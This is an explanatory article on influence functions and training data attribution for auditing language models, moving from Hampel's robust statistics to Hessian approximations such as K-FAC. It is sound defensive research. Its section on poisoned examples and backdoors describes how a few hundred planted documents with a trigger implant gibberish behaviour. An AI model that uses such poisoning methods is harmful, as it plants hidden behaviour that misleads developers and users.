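# Influence functions for tracing a model's harmful behaviour to its training data

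## What does it mean to trace a model's behaviour to its training data?

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that connects a model's behaviour to the examples that shaped it. Its best-known tool is the influence function, which estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. The idea comes from the statistician Frank Hampel's work in the 1970s on how far a single observation can move an estimate. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017, and researchers now use it to look for the training examples that made a language model behave badly.

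Suppose a company deploys an assistant for car owners. A user asks whether it is safe to work under a car supported only by a hydraulic jack, and the assistant replies that it is, as long as the ground is level. This advice is dangerous because jacks can slip or leak. An auditor with access to all the company's training texts must find out which of them produced the answer.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, deliberately built models like this by training existing language models further on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers or education, one subject at a time. They then asked each model 44 questions, collected ten replies per question, and had another language model grade every reply from 0 to 9, with grades below 3 counted as misaligned. The model trained on bad career advice gave misaligned replies about 45% of the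 time, even though many of the questions had nothing to do with careers. This percentage is a behaviour rate, which measures how often a model shows the behaviour of concern when it writes its own replies.

### How training shapes a model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To write a reply, the model draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the function's adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as $\theta$. A mid-sized model has billions of parameters.

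The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because such products become tiny, researchers take the logarithm and call the result the log-likelihood. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If a three-token reply has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of the reply is 0.01 and its log-likelihood is about −4.6. The loss is the negative of the log-likelihood, 4.6, so a lower loss means a more probable text.

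Training lowers the average loss over a set of $n$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i, \theta).$$

The training software adjusts the model's parameters using the gradient, a list of slopes showing how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The software computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, moves every parameter slightly against its slope, and repeats this with the next batch. Each example therefore affects the model through its gradient. But millions of these small changes add up in the same parameters, and the finished model contains no record of how much each example changed each parameter.

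Models are also trained in stages, and any stage could contribute to a dangerous reply. The American standards agency NIST (2025) describes pretraining as the stage in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data, and fine-tuning as the later adaptation of that model to particular tasks or subjects. The Allen Institute for AI has published the whole sequence, including the data, for one family of models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model with 32 billion parameters on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. They then trained it on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, followed by a stage of long documents. To make it an assistant, they trained it on example replies, then on pairs of better and worse replies, and finally by reinforcement learning,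 which rewards the model for good answers.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fine-tunes a model by freezing its original parameters and training a small add-on called an adapter. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA adapter of rank 32 consists of two thin tables, 4,096 by 32 and 32 by 4,096, whose product is the same size as the original table and is added to it. The thin tables hold about 262,000 numbers in total, less than 2% of the full table. Paulo and colleagues used adapters of this rank and computed gradients for the adapter parameters only. Their scores therefore compare the 5,900 pieces of bad advice with one another and do not measure the influence of what the model had learned before, including how to give advice at all.

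### Removal, resemblance and source

An auditor who asks which data caused a model's reply may want to find the examples that would change the model's behaviour if the company removed them and retrained it. Or they may want to find examples that resemble the reply, or the source of its content.

An invented training set for the car assistant shows how different ways of tracing its reply can lead to different documents. The set contains a safety leaflet that quotes the sentence "a jack is enough on level ground" as a common and deadly mistake. It also contains the forum post that first made the claim, forty copies of that post on other sites, and a fine-tuning conversation in which an assistant tells a user to ignore the warning label on a tin of paint stripper. The leaflet matches the reply most closely, yet removing it would probably make the bad advice more likely. The forum post is the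 source of the claim, but deleting it alone would change almost nothing because the forty copies would remain. Although the paint-stripper conversation never mentions a car, removing it could restore a cautious answer if that conversation is what taught the model to dismiss warnings.

Resemblance is the easiest of these to check. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a search tool that finds stretches of a model's reply that occur word for word in the training data. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about four and a half seconds. When a model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Liu and colleagues warn against reading such matches as causes of the reply, though their working assumption is that texts with overlapping wording are likely to be influential.

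A model can learn a behaviour without the training examples that most resemble it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald, who removed every phrase built like "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus and trained a model on the rest. The model still handled the construction because it had learned from related ones.

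In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) make a related distinction between corroborative and contributive sources. A corroborative source supports what a reply asserts. It need not be in the training data, and if a different model gave the same reply, the same sources would support it. A contributive source is a training example whose absence would have changed the model. The two require different evidence, and Worledge and colleagues point out that attribution methods can flag training texts as influential even when those texts are unrelated to the content of the reply. Finding the source of a claim requires both kinds of evidence, showing that the document contains the claim and that the model learned it from that document rather than from a copy.

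Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a training example were removed. An auditor who reads their output as a list of similar texts or sources misinterprets it.

### The leave-one-out effect

To make the removal question exact, the auditor first picks a target function $f$, a measured quantity that depends on the parameters, such as the log-likelihood of the jack reply. Write $\theta(D)$ for the parameters that result from training on the dataset $D$. The leave-one-out effect of an example $z_i$ is then

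$$f(\theta(D \setminus \{z_i\})) - f(\theta(D)),$$

the change in the target when the company removes that example and trains again. *CUPID* (2025), a paper on curating training data for robots, defines attribution by the same difference, with a measure of performance as the target. Suppose the log-likelihood of the jack reply is −12 under the deployed model and −15 under a model trained without one particular text. The leave-one-out effect is −3, which means that the text had made the reply about twenty times as probable. An influence score has the opposite sign for such a text, because it describes the result of giving the example more weight.

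The obvious way to compute these effects is to remove each example in turn and retrain, but this takes as many training runs as there are examples (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). For a large model, that is prohibitively expensive. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors to produce the first version of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, at an estimated cost of 2.75 million dollars. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the pretraining run alone used about 1.05 million processor hours and 1,423 megawatt-hours of electricity. The model's predecessor, OLMo 2, had about 3.2 billion training documents. Repeating the 56-day run once for each of that many documents would cost almost 9 quadrillion dollars and occupy the same cluster for about 485 million years.

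Fine-tuning takes far less compute, and 5,900 short runs might be feasible. But one run per example would not measure the effects reliably, because two training runs on identical data give somewhat different models. The adapter starts from random values and the examples arrive in random order. Paulo and colleagues trained twelve models for every version of the dataset they tested, to average out this noise. At that rate, measuring the leave-one-out effects of 5,900 examples would take 70,800 runs. Even then the effects might be too small to detect. When Paulo and colleagues removed a random fifth of the bad career advice, more than a thousand examples, the behaviour rate barely changed.

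Removing one example at a time can also miss the combined effect of a group, as with the forum post and its forty copies. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) defines a leave-$T$-out effect, which is the change that results when a whole subset $T$ is left out of training. But there are about $10^{31}$ ways to choose ten examples out of 5,900, so nobody can find the decisive group by trying them all.

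An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining the model. It uses the gradients and curvature of the loss at one set of trained parameters to calculate how fast the target would change as an example gains a little weight, then uses that rate to estimate the effect of removing the example.

### Poisoned examples and backdoors

The company may have collected the bad data by accident, or someone may have planted it. A poisoned example is a training example planted to give the model an unwanted behaviour. NIST uses the term "data poisoning" when an adversary controls part of the training data. A backdoor is an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters.

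A model can be poisoned without a trigger. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted medical misinformation in a model's training data. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the data raised the share of harmful completions by 4.8%, while the model's scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. A backdoor is even harder to notice, because the model behaves normally for an evaluator who never types the trigger.

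A small amount of planted text can change a model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

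These numbers also show a weakness of leave-one-out tests. Removing one of the 250 poisoned documents would almost certainly leave the backdoor intact, so by that test no single document is responsible for it, even though removing all of them would eliminate it. An auditor who uses influence scores to find poison is relying on each document having a small but measurable effect on the target, even where removing it would not change the model's visible behaviour.

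### The quantity behind the score

The auditor chooses $f$, but *Concept Influence* (2026) specifies that it must be differentiable, meaning that it has a gradient with respect to the parameters. The loss on a given text meets this requirement, but a count of replies that a judge has marked as harmful does not. Sindlinger and colleagues note that most work on attribution uses the loss. The auditor supplies a prompt and one particular reply as the query, and the scores rank the training examples by their effect on the loss of that reply.

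This loss can change even when the meaning of the model's answer doesn't. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that says the moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres. If removing a document led the model to answer "3,475,000 meters" instead, the loss on the original wording could shift considerably, although the two answers are equivalent. A document can also score highly because it shares an incidental feature with the query, such as its format.

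The auditor of the car assistant cares how often it gives dangerous advice, however the advice is worded. But the usual influence score estimates how a training example affects the model's loss on one fixed text.

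## What was Hampel's influence function designed to measure?

Hampel developed the influence function for problems much smaller than a language model. Suppose a surveyor measures the same distance several times, gets slightly different results and needs one best estimate. The usual choice is the arithmetic mean. Hampel (2001), in *Robust statistics*, recounts how Carl Friedrich Gauss justified this choice in 1821 by asking which pattern of errors would make the mean the best estimate. He arrived at the normal distribution, or bell curve, and less than a hundred years later almost everybody believed that real errors followed it. But even careful measurements produce extreme errors somewhat more often than the bell curve predicts. Hampel puts the share of outright blunders in routine scientific data at between 1% and 10%, and a single large blunder can pull the mean far from the true value.

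Robust statistics studies how much worse a statistical procedure performs when the data depart from its assumptions. Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis at Berkeley helped found the field, and *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) set out a way to calculate how a single observation affects an estimate.

### The derivative of an estimator

An estimator, such as the mean or the median, is a rule that turns data into an estimate. Hampel treated it as a functional $T$, a function whose input is a distribution $F$. For the five measurements 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, $F$ puts a fifth of its weight on each number, and if $T$ is the mean, $T(F) = 4$. This view is useful because the weight on a number can change smoothly, whereas a list either contains the number or doesn't.

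To find the influence of a value $x$, mix a small share $\varepsilon$ of it into the data:

$$F_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\,\delta_x,$$

where $\delta_x$ is the distribution with all its weight on $x$. The influence function is the rate at which the estimate starts to move:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T(F_\varepsilon) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For the mean, $T(F_\varepsilon) = (1-\varepsilon)T(F) + \varepsilon x$, so the influence of $x$ is $x - T(F)$. The influences at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 are −3, −2, −1, 0 and 6. The value $x$ doesn't have to be in the data, so a measurement of 50 would have an influence of 46. Plotting the influence of every possible value gives the curve in the title of Hampel's paper.

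The same derivative predicts what happens when a measurement is removed. Each of the $n$ measurements has a weight of $1/n$, so the predicted shift is the influence multiplied by $-1/n$. For the value 10, that is −6/5, or −1.2. The remaining four numbers have a mean of 2.5, so the true shift is −1.5. The prediction is a fifth too small because it divides the influence by five instead of four. With 5,900 measurements, the shortfall would be less than 0.02%.

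An older technique, the jackknife, finds the exact shifts by leaving out each observation in turn and recalculating the estimate. Statisticians use the spread of the results to judge how precise the original estimate is. If $T_{(i)}$ is the estimate without observation $i$, then $(n-1)(T - T_{(i)})$ approximates that observation's influence. For the value 10 this gives 4 × (4 − 2.5) = 6, which is exactly its influence on the mean. Applying the jackknife to a language model would require retraining it without each training example in turn.

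Replacing the 10 with 1000 raises the mean from 4 to 202 but leaves the median at 3. Removing the outlier, whether it is 10 or 1000, lowers the median only to 2.5.

The median also shows how a derivative can miss an effect. Giving the value 10 slightly less weight leaves the median at 3, so the derivative calculated on these five numbers is zero, even though removing 10 entirely shifts the median by half a unit. This problem doesn't arise on a smooth distribution, where the median's influence function is $\pm 1/(2f(m))$. Here $f(m)$ is the density of the data at the median $m$, and the sign depends on whether $x$ is above or below $m$.

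### Measuring robustness

Hampel used the shape of this curve to compare estimators. The gross-error sensitivity is the largest influence, ignoring its sign, that any value could have:

$$\gamma^* = \sup_x |\mathrm{IF}(x)|.$$

The rejection point is the distance from the centre beyond which the influence is exactly zero, so the estimator ignores anything further out. The breakdown point is the largest fraction of the data that can be arbitrarily bad without making the estimate totally unreliable. Unlike the rejection point, it is not a property of the curve.

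Peter Huber's estimator, published in 1964, is a compromise between the mean and the median. It finds the value $t$ for which the deviations $x_i - t$ add up to zero, as the mean does, but first cuts any deviation larger than a chosen limit $k$ down to $k$. With $k = 3$, the estimate for the five measurements is 3.25. The deviations are −2.25, −1.25, −0.25, 0.75 and 6.75, and they sum to zero once the last is cut to 3. Replacing 10 with 1000 does not change the estimate, because that deviation is also cut to 3.

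The comparison of estimators below is for normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1. The figures for Huber's estimator use the common choice $k = 1.345$ and assume that the spread of the data is known or comes from a separate robust estimate.

| Estimator | Gross-error sensitivity | Rejection point | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | infinite | infinite | 0 |
| Median | 1.25 | infinite | 1/2 |
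| Huber's estimator | 1.64 | infinite | 1/2 |

An infinite rejection point means that a distant outlier still has some effect, although this effect is limited for the median and Huber's estimator. Other estimators, such as John Tukey's biweight, reduce the influence of distant points smoothly to zero. According to Hampel, Huber's estimator typically loses about 10–20% in efficiency when the data contain outliers, and these estimators avoid that loss. However, their equations can have several solutions, which becomes a problem in higher dimensions.

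When the data are clean, robust estimators can be less precise than the mean. The average of the squared influence function, divided by $n$, gives the variance of the estimate in large samples. For normal data the average is 1 for the mean and about 1.57 for the median, so a surveyor who uses the median needs about 57% more measurements for the same precision. Hans Künsch, in an obituary of Hampel for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics (2018), describes how Hampel turned this trade-off into an optimisation problem. Lemma 5 of Hampel's thesis finds the estimator with the smallest variance among those that keep the influence of a single observation below a given bound. For the centre of a normal distribution, the solution is Huber's estimator. With $k = 1.345$, it needs only about 5% more data than the mean.

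### The same formula for fitted models

The mean, the median and Huber's estimator are all M-estimators, which choose the parameters $\theta$ that minimise an average loss. The mean minimises the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\theta)^2$, and the median minimises the absolute error. Where the loss is smooth, its average gradient at the minimum $\hat\theta$ is zero. When a point $z$ gains a share $\varepsilon$ of the weight, the parameters must move to a new value $\theta_\varepsilon$ that satisfies

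$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \ell(z_i, \theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z, \theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at zero gives $H\,\tfrac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta) = 0$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The influence function is therefore

$$\mathrm{IF}(z) = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

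Textbooks on robust statistics usually write $\psi$ for the negative gradient, so the same result becomes $\psi$ divided by the average of $-\partial\psi/\partial\theta$. The gradient measures how strongly a point pulls on the parameters, and the Hessian determines how far they move in response. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small pull moves them a long way.

On the five measurements, the gradient of the squared error at 10 is −6 and the Hessian is 1, so the influence is again 6. For Huber's estimator with $k = 3$, the gradient at 10 is −3. The Hessian is 4/5, because the loss is linear beyond the limit and the outlier adds no curvature. The influence is therefore 3.75, and the predicted shift on removal is −0.75, which exactly matches the estimate's fall from 3.25 to 2.5. Removing a point removes both its gradient and its curvature, but the formula accounts only for the gradient. The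 prediction is exact for Huber's estimator because the outlier has no curvature to remove. For the mean, the value 10 supplies a fifth of the curvature, and the prediction is a fifth too small.

A language model trained to minimise the average negative log-likelihood of its training texts is, in principle, another M-estimator. Its parameters number in the billions and the auditor cares about a target function $f$ rather than the parameters themselves, so the chain rule adds one more factor:

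$$-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

This is the influence score of a training example $z$. The derivation assumes that training stopped at a minimum with an invertible Hessian, and neural networks generally violate both conditions.

### From choosing estimators to inspecting data

Hampel's derivative was a tool for choosing an estimator before seeing any data. A statistician who saw that the mean's influence curve rose without limit could choose a different estimator. An auditor uses the derivative after a company has trained its model, to rank the actual training examples and decide which ones contributed to the harmful behaviour.

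Statisticians working on regression, which fits a line or a more complicated formula to data, had made a similar change of purpose by the late 1970s. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, introduced a measure now called Cook's distance. It compares the model's fitted values $\hat y$ with the values $\hat y_{(i)}$ it would produce without observation $i$:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert \hat y - \hat y_{(i)} \rVert^2}{p\,\hat\sigma^2},$$

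where $p$ is the number of parameters and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated variance of the errors. If the model is just the mean of the five measurements, the distance is 0.9 for the value 10 and 0.225 for the value 1. *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (1980) applied a version of the influence function calculated from the data to individual cases and groups of cases, with an experiment on cloud seeding in Florida as its example.

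Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, wrote that Hampel's influence curve "may be more of a hindrance than a help" in diagnosis. An analyst must construct the curve, choose one of several ways to calculate it from a sample, and choose how to reduce the result to a single number. Cook thought this process obscured the problem even in ordinary regression.

Cook also showed that deleting a point and slightly changing its weight can give different answers. The paper compares two cases, A and B, whose deletion changes the fit by the same amount, as measured by Cook's distance. A small reduction in weight, however, has a far greater effect for B than for A. The difference comes from leverage, the amount by which a point's own fitted value moves when its observed value rises by one unit. A point far from the others has high leverage because the line must pass close to it. In linear regression,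 the derivative recovers a fraction $1-h$ of the true deletion effect, where $h$ is the leverage. Cook's figures correspond to a leverage of 0.95 for A and 0.01 for B, so the derivative would recover 5% of the deletion effect for A and 99% for B. For the mean of five numbers, every point has a leverage of 1/5, which is why the prediction was −1.2 instead of −1.5.

An accurate measure of influence does not show that a data point is wrong. Cook treats a large distance as a reason to inspect an observation carefully for gross errors. Hampel warns that some outliers are genuine and may be the most important observations in the sample. For example, if a survey marker seems to have moved, someone may have made a mistake, or the ground may have shifted. An auditor who finds a training example with a high influence score therefore still has to read it to judge whether anything is wrong with it.

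### How outliers hide one another

Bad data points are harder to find when there are several, because each can hide the effect of the others. Statisticians call this masking. Suppose an analyst fits a line through the origin, $y = \beta x$, to four ordinary points at $x = 1$, $y = 0$ and one outlier at $x = 10$, $y = 10$. The least-squares slope is $\sum xy / \sum x^2 = 100/104$, or about 0.96. Deleting the outlier reduces the slope to 0, so a leave-one-out test detects this single outlier.

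Adding an exact copy of the outlier raises the slope to 200/204, about 0.98. Deleting either copy then lowers the slope by only 0.019, because the remaining copy keeps it close to 1. Deleting both lowers it to 0. The influence function does no better than the leave-one-out test. It predicts a change of −0.0096 for each copy, and the two predictions add up to about a fiftieth of the true joint effect. The fitted line's errors are misleading too. The line misses each outlier by about 0.2 and each ordinary point by 0.98, so an analyst looking for badly fitted data would suspect the ordinary points. The forty copies of the forum post in the car-assistant example could mask one another's influence in the same way.

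A single outlier can even distort the estimates used to detect it. In the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1000, the outlier raises the standard deviation to about 446 and so lies only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. A rule that discards anything more than three standard deviations away would keep it. In her course notes on robust statistics, Loh says that outliers may be difficult to recognise without first having a fairly robust estimate. Influence scores for an ordinary language model don't start from such an estimate, because the auditor calculates them at parameters that the bad data have already shifted.

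Cook acknowledged that tests which delete one case at a time are subject to masking, and that methods for deleting groups were hard to use and poorly understood. He instead proposed changing the weights of many cases slightly at once and looking for the combination that changes the fit most. This can reveal groups that deserve attention, but the method is still local, so it describes only small changes around the original weights.

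### Guarantees that do not carry over

The derivative applies to any sufficiently smooth fitted model, but the protection Hampel sought comes from the choice of estimator. Ordinary language model training does not limit the influence of an example. Developers often cap the gradient of each batch, which limits a single update but not the combined effect of many. Differentially private training does limit the effect of one example, by capping each example's gradient separately and adding random noise.

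Ordinary training also doesn't guarantee a useful breakdown point. Even in robust regression, Hampel cites a result by Ricardo Maronna and others that a broad class of methods has a breakdown point of at most $1/p$, where $p$ is the number of parameters. For 262,000 parameters, the size of the adapter for a single table described earlier, that would be less than 0.0004% of the data. Methods with a breakdown point of one half exist, but they need so much computing power that Hampel considered them usable only for models with few parameters. The 250 documents that created a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments did not cause a breakdown in Hampel's strict sense, because the rest of the model's behaviour did not become arbitrarily bad.

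For a classical estimator such as the mean, Hampel's theory also gives a margin of error, because the average squared influence is a variance, provided that the observations are independent and the sample is large compared with the number of parameters. An influence score for a language model comes without this margin of error, because training texts contain material copied from one another and the resulting model varies from run to run.

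The gap between predicted and true removal effects is small only when leverage is low. In linear regression with $p$ parameters and $n$ observations, the leverages add up to $p$, so their average is $p/n$. With two parameters and a thousand observations, the average is 0.002, and the derivative closely approximates the effect of a typical deletion. As the number of parameters approaches the number of observations, the average leverage approaches 1 and the derivative recovers less of the true effect. Paulo and colleagues had 5,900 training examples, far fewer than the 262,000 parameters in the adapter they used for one table.

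## How is an influence score computed for a neural network?

An influence score combines the gradient of the target function, the gradient of one training example's loss and the Hessian of the average training loss. Ordinary training software already computes gradients, but the Hessian is harder to compute because it has an entry for every pair of parameters. Even an adapter with 262,000 parameters has a Hessian of about 69 billion entries, which would fill 275 gigabytes. Koh and Liang (2017) showed in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* how to calculate the scores without constructing the Hessian, and most later methods replace it with an approximation that takes less computation.

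### Deriving the score

Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average training loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. Koh and Liang give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, so the new parameters $\theta_\varepsilon$ minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z, \theta).$$

Hampel's version takes the extra weight from the rest of the data, while Koh and Liang's adds it without reducing the other weights. The derivative is the same either way because the average gradient is zero at the original minimum.

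Setting the gradient of this sum to zero and differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ therefore gives the same result as for other M-estimators: the parameters move at the rate $-H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z, \hat\theta)$. By the chain rule, any differentiable target $f$ changes at the rate

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

A positive score means that more weight on the example raises the target. Removal corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, which gives the predicted leave-one-out effect:

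$$f(\theta(D \setminus \{z\})) - f(\theta(D)) \approx -\frac{I_f(z)}{n}.$$

For a model trained on 5,900 pieces of bad advice, a score of 590 predicts that removing the example would lower the log-likelihood of the queried reply by 0.1, making the reply about 10% less probable.

Published scores don't all use the same sign. Koh and Liang use the loss on a test example as the target, so a positive score in their paper marks a training example that makes the prediction worse. The log-likelihood is the negative of the loss, and this cancels the minus sign in the formula:

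$$I_f(z) = \nabla\ell(\text{query}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z, \hat\theta).$$

Sindlinger and colleagues use this form. An auditor who switches between tools has to check the sign convention before deciding which end of the ranking to remove.

The derivation requires a minimum with an invertible Hessian, a smooth loss, and a change in the training example's weight small enough for a straight-line approximation. Koh and Liang also assume that the loss is strictly convex, meaning it is shaped like a single bowl. When a neural network breaks these assumptions, only retraining can show how much that matters.

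Koh and Liang first used the scores on simpler models, including one trained on data they had deliberately skewed. They took the hospital records of about 20,000 diabetic patients and removed 20 of the 24 young children, leaving four, of whom three had returned to hospital within 30 days. A logistic regression trained on these records wrongly classified many children in the test set. The cause was not clear from its coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one that marked a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang calculated the scores for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Giving more weight to the three who had returned made the correct prediction less likely, while giving more weight to the fourth made it more likely.

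### A two-parameter example

The inverse Hessian can reverse the order of two training examples. Suppose a model has two parameters, with

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \nabla f = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \nabla\ell_A = \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \nabla\ell_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising either parameter by one unit raises the target by the same amount. Example A's loss gradient lies along the first parameter and is four times as large as example B's, which lies along the second. But the loss curves 16 times as sharply along the first parameter, so the rest of the training data limits A's effect far more than B's.

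| Method | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 2 | 0.5 |
| Inverse Hessian | 0.5 | 2 |
| Inverse Hessian with damping of 4 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Gradient similarity, $-\nabla f^\top \nabla\ell(z)$, ignores curvature and ranks A first, with a value of 2 against 0.5 for B. The influence score divides each value by the curvature in its direction, which gives 2/4 = 0.5 for A and 0.5/0.25 = 2 for B, so B ranks first.

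Gradient similarity measures the immediate effect of training on an example. One ordinary training step on $z$ with a step size of $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z)$, which changes the target by about $-\eta\,\nabla f^\top\nabla\ell(z)$. With a step size of 0.1, a step on A raises the target by 0.2 and a step on B raises it by 0.05. A therefore has the larger immediate effect, but B has the larger effect if training continues until the model reaches its new minimum. TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up these products over several copies of the model saved during training. It avoids the Hessian but needs a new set of training gradients for each saved copy.

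Damping adds a positive number $\lambda$ to every entry on the Hessian's diagonal. With $\lambda = 4$, the two curvatures become 8 and 4.25, and A ranks first again. The order changes at $\lambda = 1$, where both examples score 0.4. As $\lambda$ grows, differences in curvature affect the scores less, and the ranking approaches that of gradient similarity.

*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) describes how damping multiplies the contribution to the score by $h/(h+\lambda)$ in a direction with curvature $h$. In the example, damping keeps half of the contribution along the first parameter and only 6% along the second. An auditor who increases the damping to stabilise a calculation may therefore suppress the directions in which a training example had most of its effect.

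### Making the Hessian invertible

Some damping is usually necessary because developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The loss can then curve downwards in some directions and be flat in others. Dividing by a negative curvature reverses the sign of that direction's contribution, and dividing by a curvature near zero makes the contribution very large.

Koh and Liang calculated influence scores, with damping of 0.01, for an image classifier with 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 training steps. They then removed the 100 most influential images one at a time and continued training for 30,000 steps after each removal. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

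Later methods usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix,

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^\top C_i J_i,$$

where $J_i$ describes how the network's outputs on example $i$ change with each parameter, and $C_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. This matrix leaves out the curvature of the network itself, as if its outputs changed in straight lines when the parameters moved. In return, its curvature is never negative, so any positive damping makes it invertible.

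*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses the damped version, $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}$. The resulting score estimates the effect of adjusting the trained model to fit the example slightly better, with a penalty for changing its parameters or its outputs on the other training data. It does not approximate the effect of full retraining.

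For a language model, $G$ is the average of $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient of the log-likelihood of tokens the model generated. Many methods that need less compute instead use gradients on the actual training text, which are already available, but Grosse and colleagues warn that the resulting matrix has less favourable properties.

### EK-FAC

To score a query, software only needs the inverse matrix multiplied by the query's gradient:

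$$v = (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla f.$$

The score of each training example $z$ is then $-v^\top\nabla\ell(z)$. This order requires solving for $v$ once per query instead of solving a separate problem for every training example.

Koh and Liang found $v$ by repeated approximation. They used a technique that multiplies the Hessian by any vector in about the time of one gradient calculation, without storing the Hessian. One such algorithm, LiSSA, starts from $r = \nabla f$ and repeats the update

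$$r \leftarrow \nabla f + r - \alpha(\tilde G + \lambda I)\,r,$$

where $\tilde G$ is an estimate of $G$ from a small batch and $\alpha$ is a step size. The product $\alpha r$ approaches $v$. In the two-parameter example, with exact curvature, no damping and $\alpha = 0.25$, the first component is correct from the start. The second needs 71 updates to come within 1%, because the loss is so flat in that direction. In a large network LiSSA often needs thousands of updates, each costing at least as much as a gradient, and it must start again for every query.

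K-FAC avoids this repetition by approximating $G$ with a matrix that is easy to invert. A layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix, and each token's gradient for that matrix is the gradient at the layer's outputs multiplied by the inputs. K-FAC therefore stores one small matrix, $A$, describing how the inputs vary together and another, $S$, describing how the output gradients vary together. It approximates the layer's part of $G$ by the Kronecker product $A \otimes S$, in which every entry is an entry of $A$ times an entry of $S$.

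For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, the layer's full part of $G$ would have about 281 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ have 16.8 million each. Only these two smaller matrices need to be inverted. If $V$ is the query gradient reshaped to match the table, the undamped result is $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$. K-FAC ignores all interactions between layers and any tendency for large inputs to coincide with large output gradients.

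EK-FAC corrects part of the second simplification. Suppose the inputs have average squares of 4 and 1 in two directions, and the output gradients have average squares of 2 and 0.5 in two directions. K-FAC estimates the four combined curvatures as the products 8, 2, 2 and 0.5. EK-FAC keeps the same directions but measures the average squared gradient along each combination, which could give 5, 3, 2 and 1. For a square table of weights, EK-FAC stores matrices that take up about three times as much memory as the table.

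It is unclear whether EK-FAC's correction is worth the extra pass over the data. Sindlinger and colleagues used plain K-FAC in their main experiments because they saw no clear improvement in attribution with EK-FAC. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC should be more accurate than LiSSA for large models, but they assume that EK-FAC has exactly the right directions and errs only in the curvature along them. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC and LiSSA about equally accurate, and both better than gradient similarity, in tests that included a language model with 810 million parameters. They measured accuracy against the small adjustment to the trained model, not full retraining.

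### Scores for models with 52 billion parameters

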